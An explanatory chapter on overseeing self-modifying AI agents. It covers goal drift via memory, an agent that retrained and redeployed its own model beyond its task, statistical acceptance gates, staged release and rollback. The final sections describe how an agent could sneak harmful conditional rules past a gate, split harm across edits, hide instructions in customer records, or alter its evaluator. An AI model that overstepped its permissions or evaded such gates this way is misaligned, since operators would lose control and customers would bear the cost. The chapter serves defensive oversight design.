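An agent with a long task has to reflect on whether each subgoal is worth pursuing, and it might come to question its main goal or its instructions in the same way. It might also replace many specific values with one simple principle, as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, the view that only total well-being matters. An agent with a lasting memory can save such conclusions, whereas an ordinary chatbot loses them when the conversation ends. This part of the argument rests mainly on analogy, and researchers disagree about whether an agent that questions its subgoals would go on to question its main goal.

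Goals might also spread from one agent to another through a shared memory. Goals that involve influencing later agents could spread more easily than others, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to write it where its successors will read it. The experiments on inherited drift partly support this, since some models picked up GPT-4o mini's drift from its history, but GPT-4o mini hadn't tried to influence the models that came after it.

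If any of this happens, pre-release safety tests become less informative. This is the best-supported part of the argument. In the 40 cases by Shao and colleagues, every model behaved safely without a history, so a test with an empty memory would have missed the problem. A tester can fill an agent's memory with invented entries, but it is hard to imitate months of experience in which each event led to the next.

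The main reply is that the danger depends heavily on the kind of learning, and the researchers who make the argument largely agree. Learning is less dangerous when its edits are bounded, so they can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that passed the tests, and readable, so a person can see what changed. The shop can compare this month's instructions with last month's, delete a bad line, or filter what the agent saves, but it can't do the same with millions of altered weights. However, if unbounded and unreadable learning produced much more capable agents, competition could push developers to use it anyway.

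Readable edits reduce the risk but don't remove it. The shop's five-star cases are all easy to read and correct. AFlow's workflow looked harmless, and tampering in ordinary code apparently survived for dozens of iterations. A person who reads each edit separately could miss all of these problems, so the shop also has to test how the agent behaves with its accumulated memory. Text is also easier to copy than weights, so a bad goal could spread more easily.

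### When an agent replaces its own model

The distinction between editing a harness and changing a model holds only while the agent can't access the model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a coding agent given the routine maintenance task of correcting an application's wrong answers. The application and the agent ran on the same open-weight model. Nobody had told the agent to change the model, but it trained a new version and deployed it for both the application and future instances of itself.

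In related experiments, modified models reproduced sensitive information without access to its source, and one lost a refusal it had learned. Such changes affected every service that used the model. The result isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a business, because Irregular set up the experiment so that the agent could reach the weights, and agents proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it. Replacing the model changes the weights, so it isn't a self-edit. But an operator who lets an agent repair its own harness can rely on the weights staying fixed only if the agent lacks permission to change them.

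## Testing a proposed policy change before it is kept

An acceptance gate is the procedure for deciding whether to keep a proposed self-edit in the harness. The simplest gate reruns a set of cases with the edit and keeps the edit if the average score rises. SkillOpt and many similar systems use this rule, but an average can mislead.

An overall score doesn't show which cases changed. Suppose a gate tests edits on 100 cases, of which the current version solves 90. An edit that fixes four of the ten failures but breaks three of the 90 successes raises the score to 91, so the gate keeps it. The gate then compares the next edit with a version that already fails those three cases.

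The average also rewards luck, because the best of many useless edits will score higher by chance. Decision theorists call this the Optimizer's Curse.

### Counting wins against regressions

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, replace the average with a case-by-case comparison of the current version and the edited version. Both run on the same cases. A case is a win if only the edited version solves it, and a regression if only the current version does. The test counts only wins and regressions, because the other cases don't distinguish the two versions.

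Let $w$ be the number of wins and $\ell$ the number of regressions. The operator chooses a weight $\lambda \ge 1$, the number of wins needed to make up for one regression, so the net gain is $w - \lambda\ell$. To find out whether a positive gain could be luck, let $q$ be the probability that a case on which the versions differ is a win. Each such case adds $q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only if

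$$q > q_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is one half when $\lambda = 1$ and two thirds when $\lambda = 2$. If $q$ were exactly at the threshold, the number of wins among $m = w + \ell$ cases would follow a binomial distribution. The chance of at least $w$ wins would then be

$$p = \sum_{k=w}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, q_\lambda^{\,k}\,(1-q_\lambda)^{m-k}$$

SAGE accepts the edit if the net gain is positive, $p$ is below a chosen level such as 0.05, and the edit breaks no more than a set share of the cases that the current version solves. Otherwise it keeps the current version.

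| Wins | Regressions | $p$ if $\lambda = 1$ | $p$ if $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Five wins and three regressions could easily be luck, but eight wins and no regressions would pass with either weight. The third row is the mistaken instruction to refund every broken item at once, which corrects 20 letters a day and makes five correct ones wrong. If the shop replayed a full day of requests, this edit would pass with $\lambda = 1$ and fail with $\lambda = 2$. The weight therefore matters as much as the statistics, and the shop has to choose it based on how much harm a new mistake does.

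With the rule that told the lookup agent to fetch further pages, the pipeline solved four more development cases. Even if the rule broke none, four wins are too few to pass at the 5% level, as the last row shows. No edit could pass on the shop's 40 validation cases either, because the pipeline already solves 36 of them, leaving at most four to win. A good pipeline has few failures left, so the gate needs a large set of cases or one with many past failures.

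To test the gate, Wang and colleagues kept SkillOpt's method of writing edits and changed only the acceptance rule. They used five benchmarks and four open-weight models, with the same number of proposed edits for each gate. The regression rate is the share of already solved cases that an accepted edit breaks. With DeepSeek-V4, the results were:

| Benchmark | Regression rate, average rule | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, average rule | Final score, SAGE |
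|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 36.5% | 0% | 34.2 | 48.8 |
| OfficeQA | 42.8% | 0% | 32.9 | 45.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0% | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| SearchQA | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.7 | 84.2 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.6 | 72.9 |

SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same rate in the other. It had the highest final score in all 20, averaging 8.7 points more than SkillOpt's own gate. A version that compared cases individually but skipped the significance test gained 6.2 of those points, so most of the benefit came from counting regressions.

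Wang and colleagues conclude that the gate helps most where the average rule causes the most regressions. ALFWorld doesn't fit this pattern well, because its score rose more than SpreadsheetBench's even though it had few regressions to prevent. A gate that rejected every edit would also have a regression rate of zero, so a zero rate alone doesn't show that a gate selects edits well. The study doesn't report how many edits each gate accepted or how the starting skills scored, so some of the gain could come from keeping a good starting skill intact. Chance also inflates the regression rates for both gates, because an unchanged agent that solves a case half the time will often pass it on the first run and fail it on the second.

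The test requires results that are either right or wrong, and it may never accept a small but steady improvement. Its error rate applies to one comparison between two fixed versions, but the loop uses the same validation cases repeatedly.

### A gate around a working agent

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar et al., 2026) describes a check on an agent that is already running. The agent writes behavioral rules for itself when something goes wrong, and a separate program selects which rules stay in force for later tasks.

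After every turn, the agent waits while an evaluation service scores the turn from 0 to 1 for task completion and coherence. The harness stores the best score. It reports a stall if ten turns pass without a gain of at least 0.02 and the best score is still below 0.5. It reports a drop if the score falls more than 0.15 below the best. Low early scores on an unfinished task therefore don't cause an alarm by themselves. However, the stall trigger can't fire before the eleventh turn, and the median run had only 6 to 11 scored turns, depending on the model and benchmark. In the refund pipeline, where a run takes only a few steps, only the drop trigger would be useful.

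A stall or drop triggers a closer check of the latest turn's tool calls and their arguments. If this check also finds a fault, the harness stores the run as a case it can replay. Otherwise, it only tells the agent about the trend. The agent can then open the trace and write a rule. For example, after a customer wrongly had to return a broken lamp, the decision agent might write, "If a price has no decimals, check it against the catalog first." The rules are in files outside the conversation, and the agent sees an index of them and opens the files it needs.

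To test a rule, the harness replays up to three stored failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases, which are stored runs that scored well on at least one measure. A run that failed to complete its task can still be a protected case if its tool calls were correct. The harness keeps the rule only if it raises the target score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and no score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

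If replay is impossible or inconclusive, the harness uses a forward trial. It leaves the rule in force for the next three sessions and keeps it if the original problem doesn't return or becomes less frequent by at least five percentage points. This is much weaker evidence than replay, because if a problem normally occurs in one session out of ten, a useless rule has a 73% chance of passing. When there is no earlier record, the harness assumes the problem occurred in every earlier session, so it rejects the rule only if the problem occurs in all three trial sessions. The trial also has no protected cases. On Terminal-Bench, where the harness couldn't replay anything, it kept all 70 proposed rules.

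Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on AppWorld, Terminal-Bench and the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, with and without the harness. In these 16 pairs of runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. The gate rejected 383 rules because of their replay results. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. A gate that tested rules only on the original failure would have kept all 211.

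The 55% figure could overstate or understate how many rules are harmful. The gate compares at least four scores on as many as five cases and rejects a rule if any score falls. If each of 20 comparisons had a 3% chance of showing a random fall, the gate would reject a harmless rule 46% of the time. Nobody has repeated the replays to see how often the verdict changes. The figure could be too low because two protected cases can reveal only a few of the possible side effects. Replay decided only 803 of the 2,306 proposals, so about two thirds of the rules that the gate kept had passed only the forward trial.

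The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the gains had a 95% interval that excluded zero. The clearer of the two was a rise from 0.701 to 0.723 on AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra. Together, the 16 gains are better evidence of a small benefit than the individual intervals suggest, although the pairs share tasks and so aren't independent. The total cost rose 72%, from $177 to $304. The agent also had to wait for the evaluation after each turn, which in the worst case increased the time per run from 20 seconds to 175.

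These gains aren't evidence that the gate itself helps, because Tayebati and colleagues compared an agent that had the whole harness with one that had none of it. The benefit might come from the alerts, or from letting the agent write rules at all. They describe but didn't run the comparison that would settle this, in which every rule takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same.

### When approved rules add up to a decline

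Edits that are good individually can still add up to a bad harness. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent with the harness was ahead of the ordinary agent by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks and behind by 0.016 in the last. Over the same period, the average number of active rules, each of which had passed the gate individually, rose from 13 to 70, and the text the model processed per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the ordinary agent's.

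Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have competed for the model's attention or contradicted each other, but their data aren't enough to tell which. The decline might also be partly chance. Its p-value is 0.022, but it is the clearest of five trends, and at least one of five would be that clear by luck about 10% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the number of rules grew from 10 to 47 on the same benchmark without a decline.

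The harness checks for this problem by replaying the stored cases with all the active rules together, but this check was poorly suited to detecting the decline. The stored cases come from earlier failures, while the decline was spread across ordinary tasks, and the average loss was below the check's threshold of 0.05 per case. The agent may also open different rule files in a replay than it would in live use.

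The shop can guard against this by setting a maximum number of rules, which the study didn't do, and by regularly comparing the whole harness with a fixed older version, using the same new cases for both. Comparing each edited version only with the one just before it can miss a slow decline. If the gate allows a loss of half a percentage point per edit, 20 edits could lower the success rate by ten points even though each one passed.

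### An error budget for an endless series of edits

Suppose the gate accepts a useless edit only 5% of the time. If the agent keeps proposing useless edits, the chance that at least one gets through exceeds 50% by the fourteenth, and accepted edits stay in the harness. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, limits the error over the whole series instead. The operator sets a total budget $\delta_0$, the highest acceptable chance of ever approving an edit by mistake. The $k$-th edit to reach the full test may use only

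$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}, \qquad Z \approx 3.39$$

These shares add up to $\delta_0$ even if the series never ends. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within the budget. Shares of $\delta_0/k$ wouldn't work, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. An earlier system, the Statistical Gödel Machine, uses shares of that form, but its operator has to fix the number of edits in advance.

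The table applies a 10% budget to SAGE's test with $\lambda = 1$. The last column gives the number of wins an edit needs if it causes no regressions.

| Edit | Permitted error | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.1% | 5 |
| 2nd | 1.2% | 7 |
| 10th | 0.05% | 11 |
| 100th | 0.0014% | 17 |

Later edits need more evidence, but they usually have fewer failures left to repair. If the pipeline fails ten of 100 cases, the tenth edit can't pass even if it repairs all ten. The shop would then have to collect more cases or send only its most promising edits to the full test.

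Sengupta's gate measures rewards between 0 and 1 instead of counting wins. It runs the current and edited harnesses on the same tasks, with the same random seeds where possible, and calculates a lower bound on the edit's average gain in reward. The bound uses the same mathematics as the bettor's wealth used to detect a decline, so it stays valid even if the gate checks it after every task and stops early. If the evidence isn't strong enough, the gate keeps the current harness.

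The budget holds only if each test is valid given everything that happened before it, so the team has to hide the test results from the editing agent or use new cases for each test.

Little practical evidence supports this gate so far. In a run on 52 software repairs with GPT-5.5, it accepted no edits. Sengupta left it out of the runs of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for the other components together. The run without accepted edits solved 36 tasks, while a control run with the same configuration solved 29, so chance alone produced a difference of seven. The full system solved 34. Sengupta credits it with a gain of five over the control, which is smaller than the difference produced by chance.

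### Edits that change the conditions of their own test

An accepted edit can change the requests that arrive later, for example by encouraging customers to report breakages, and the shop's old cases won't contain these claims. Sengupta therefore subtracts a correction from the lower bound:

$$\text{corrected bound} = \text{lower bound on the gain} - \varepsilon \cdot W_1$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two versions' rewards, which is the average distance one set of rewards would have to move to match the other. The factor $\varepsilon$ represents how strongly the environment reacts to a change in policy. The gate accepts the edit if the corrected bound is no worse than a small permitted loss. For example, if the lower bound is a gain of 0.03 and the distance is 0.10, the corrected bound is 0.01 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.02 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

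The correction depends on $\varepsilon$, which nobody can measure reliably. Sengupta has the operator choose its value and leaves open whether the complete gate keeps its guarantee when the agent affects its own test conditions.

The distance also measures changes in rewards rather than in customer behavior. If every refund is either right or wrong, $W_1$ is the difference between the two success rates, so the correction subtracts a fixed share of the observed gain whether or not the edit encourages false claims. The shop would learn more by releasing the edit to a few customers and watching what they ask for. The gate also tests for trends in the current version's scores and requires more evidence when those scores are already changing.

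### What the editing agent must not control

None of these tests is worth much if the agent that proposes an edit can influence the verdict. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the environment where the agent works. In Tayebati and colleagues' harness, the agent has no tool for changing the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of accepted rules. For the refund pipeline, the limits might look like this:

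| Item | Can the editing agent read it? | Can it change it? | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Only the published criteria | No | An edit redefines a correct refund |
| Held-out cases | No | No | An edit contains the answers |
| Logs | Yes | No | A failed edit disappears from the record |
| Permissions | Yes | No | An edit raises the refund limit |
| Gate and error budget | Only the rules | No | An edit lowers the threshold for the next one |

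The agent can also affect the evaluator indirectly. If the evaluator reads amounts through lookup code that the agent is allowed to edit, a change to that code can alter the verdict. The evaluator should therefore use its own code to read the payment ledger.

Some gates check only the wording of an edit. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*, Feng, Wang and Sun (2026) have a language model compare the old and new versions of a skill. The model gives one score from 0 to 1 for whether the useful old rules are still there, and another for whether the new guidance applies beyond the failures that prompted it. Both scores must be at least 0.5. This check takes little compute and can catch a deleted rule, but it doesn't test how an agent behaves with the new text. In the paper's experiments, the same model also wrote the edits, so it may have missed the same flaws when reviewing them as when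 writing them.

An evaluator that the agent cannot alter can still be wrong. During development, Tayebati and colleagues found that their judges were penalizing the agent for using the harness's own diagnostic tools. This error appeared in 14% of the judges' sampled explanations and produced 31 false scores of zero. After a change to the judges' instructions, it appeared in 0.17% and produced one false zero. Whenever the shop corrects its evaluator, it has to rescore both the current and the edited policy with the corrected version, or it may mistake the correction for an improvement in the policy.

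### Approval and staged release

The shop should give every accepted edit a version number and record the old and new text, the cases the edit improved and made worse, and the name of whoever approved it. The record should also include the harness, its memory and the model's version, because the edit's effect may depend on all of them.

People can't examine every proposal closely. Reviewing the 2,306 rules in Tayebati and colleagues' study at five minutes each would have taken 192 hours. The shop could let minor memory notes through automatically and require approval for changes to instructions, tools and control code, because those changes affect more customers. The reviewer should see which cases the edit broke as well as the average score, because one of those cases might be a fraud check.

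A proposed change needs testing even if a person would approve it. In Sengupta's system, about half of the proposed code changes failed to apply, apparently because the model had copied plus and minus signs from a list of changes. Removing the signs was an obvious repair, and a person might well have approved it. But when the system tested the repair on 34 recorded failures, none of them were fixed.

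After approval, the shop can send a random 10% of customers to the new version and leave the rest on the old one. It should assign versions by customer, not by request, so that someone who writes twice gets the same version both times. Running both versions at once separates the edit's effect from changes in the requests. If both versions get worse on the same day, the edit is probably not the cause.

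A staged release prevents the most errors when the shop can grade only a fraction of its requests. Suppose the new version lowers the success rate from 90% to 80%, and the shop can grade ten requests a day. The monitor described earlier would take about 16 days to raise an alarm. In that time, the new version would cause about 310 additional wrong letters if released to all customers, or about 31 if released to 10% of them, provided that all ten requests graded each day come from the new version. If the shop could grade every request, both releases would cause about 16 additional wrong letters before the alarm, but the staged one would spread them over eight days.

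### Rollback

The shop should decide before the release what will make it return to the old version, such as an alarm from the monitor or a single payment above the limit. It also has to make sure the old version still works, since a tool may have changed in the meantime.

Removing one edit from the middle of a series is harder, because later edits may depend on it. Suppose the shop adds code that converts every price from cents to dollars, and later adds a rule that orders above $100 need a second check. If the shop removes the conversion while the tool still returns cents, the second check will apply to almost every order. The shop therefore has to test the remaining edits together before using them.

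Some edits should also come with a condition for removing them. The conversion code is useful only while the lookup tool returns cents. If the record links the edit to that fault, whoever repairs the tool knows to run the desk case, in which the price is already in dollars, and to remove the code if that case fails.

Restoring the old instructions does not remove any notes the new version wrote to the agent's memory. To find these notes, the shop has to mark each note with the version that wrote it.

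### A new baseline after each edit

An accepted edit changes what normal behavior looks like. If the decision agent now checks the catalog before every refund, for example, it makes more tool calls. The shop therefore has to use healthy runs of the new version to recalibrate the monitors of tool use, run length and wording. It also has to measure the LLM judge's error rates again.

The validation score is a poor baseline for the success rate after an edit, because the gate accepted the edit partly on the basis of that score. Suppose the true rate has risen from 90% to 94%. After one day of full grading, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the shop can't yet distinguish 94% from 92%. After a week, it is about 0.6 points. Until then, the shop can keep the old standard of 90% as a minimum. Afterwards, it should raise the standard so that a fall back to 90% counts as a decline. If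 the success rate drops after an edit, the lower rate shouldn't automatically become the new standard, because monitoring would then treat the damage from the edit as normal.

After a policy change, the monitor's running total should restart from zero so that evidence about the old version doesn't affect the verdict on the new one. *Many Steps into One* studies stored answers that let an agent skip several steps of reasoning but become wrong when the underlying facts change. Some memory systems count each answer's successes and failures and remove it only when the failures outweigh the successes, so old successes can keep an outdated answer in use. In the paper's test, this method left about half of 156 outdated answers in use at the end, compared with 2% for a detector like the shop's CUSUM. The paper recommends restarting an answer's trial whenever its facts change. An edited refund policy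 also needs a new trial, even if the old version had a year of good results.

### Harms that a gate can miss

A gate can detect only the problems that its test cases and scores measure. The harness by Tayebati and colleagues measures whether the agent does its tasks reliably, so a rule that exposes a customer's address could pass if the refund is correct. The shop can add a privacy score only if it has thought of that risk.

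A forward trial can itself do harm, because the agent follows the new rule before the rule has passed the gate. If the rule concerns refunds, the three trial sessions can pay out real money, and rejecting the rule later won't recover it. The shop should test such rules with a simulated payment tool, then limit how much the new version can pay out during its staged release.

The methods also assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat them, and Tayebati and colleagues state this explicitly. An agent could try to get a harmful rule accepted by writing it to apply only to orders above $5,000, or only after a certain date. If no test case meets the condition, the rule causes no regressions, and running the same cases more often won't reveal it. The agent could also divide the harm among several edits that each pass, or store instructions somewhere the gate doesn't check, such as a customer's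 record. A fixed refund limit in the payment system would still cap the loss on each payment, because the agent can't change that limit by editing its harness.
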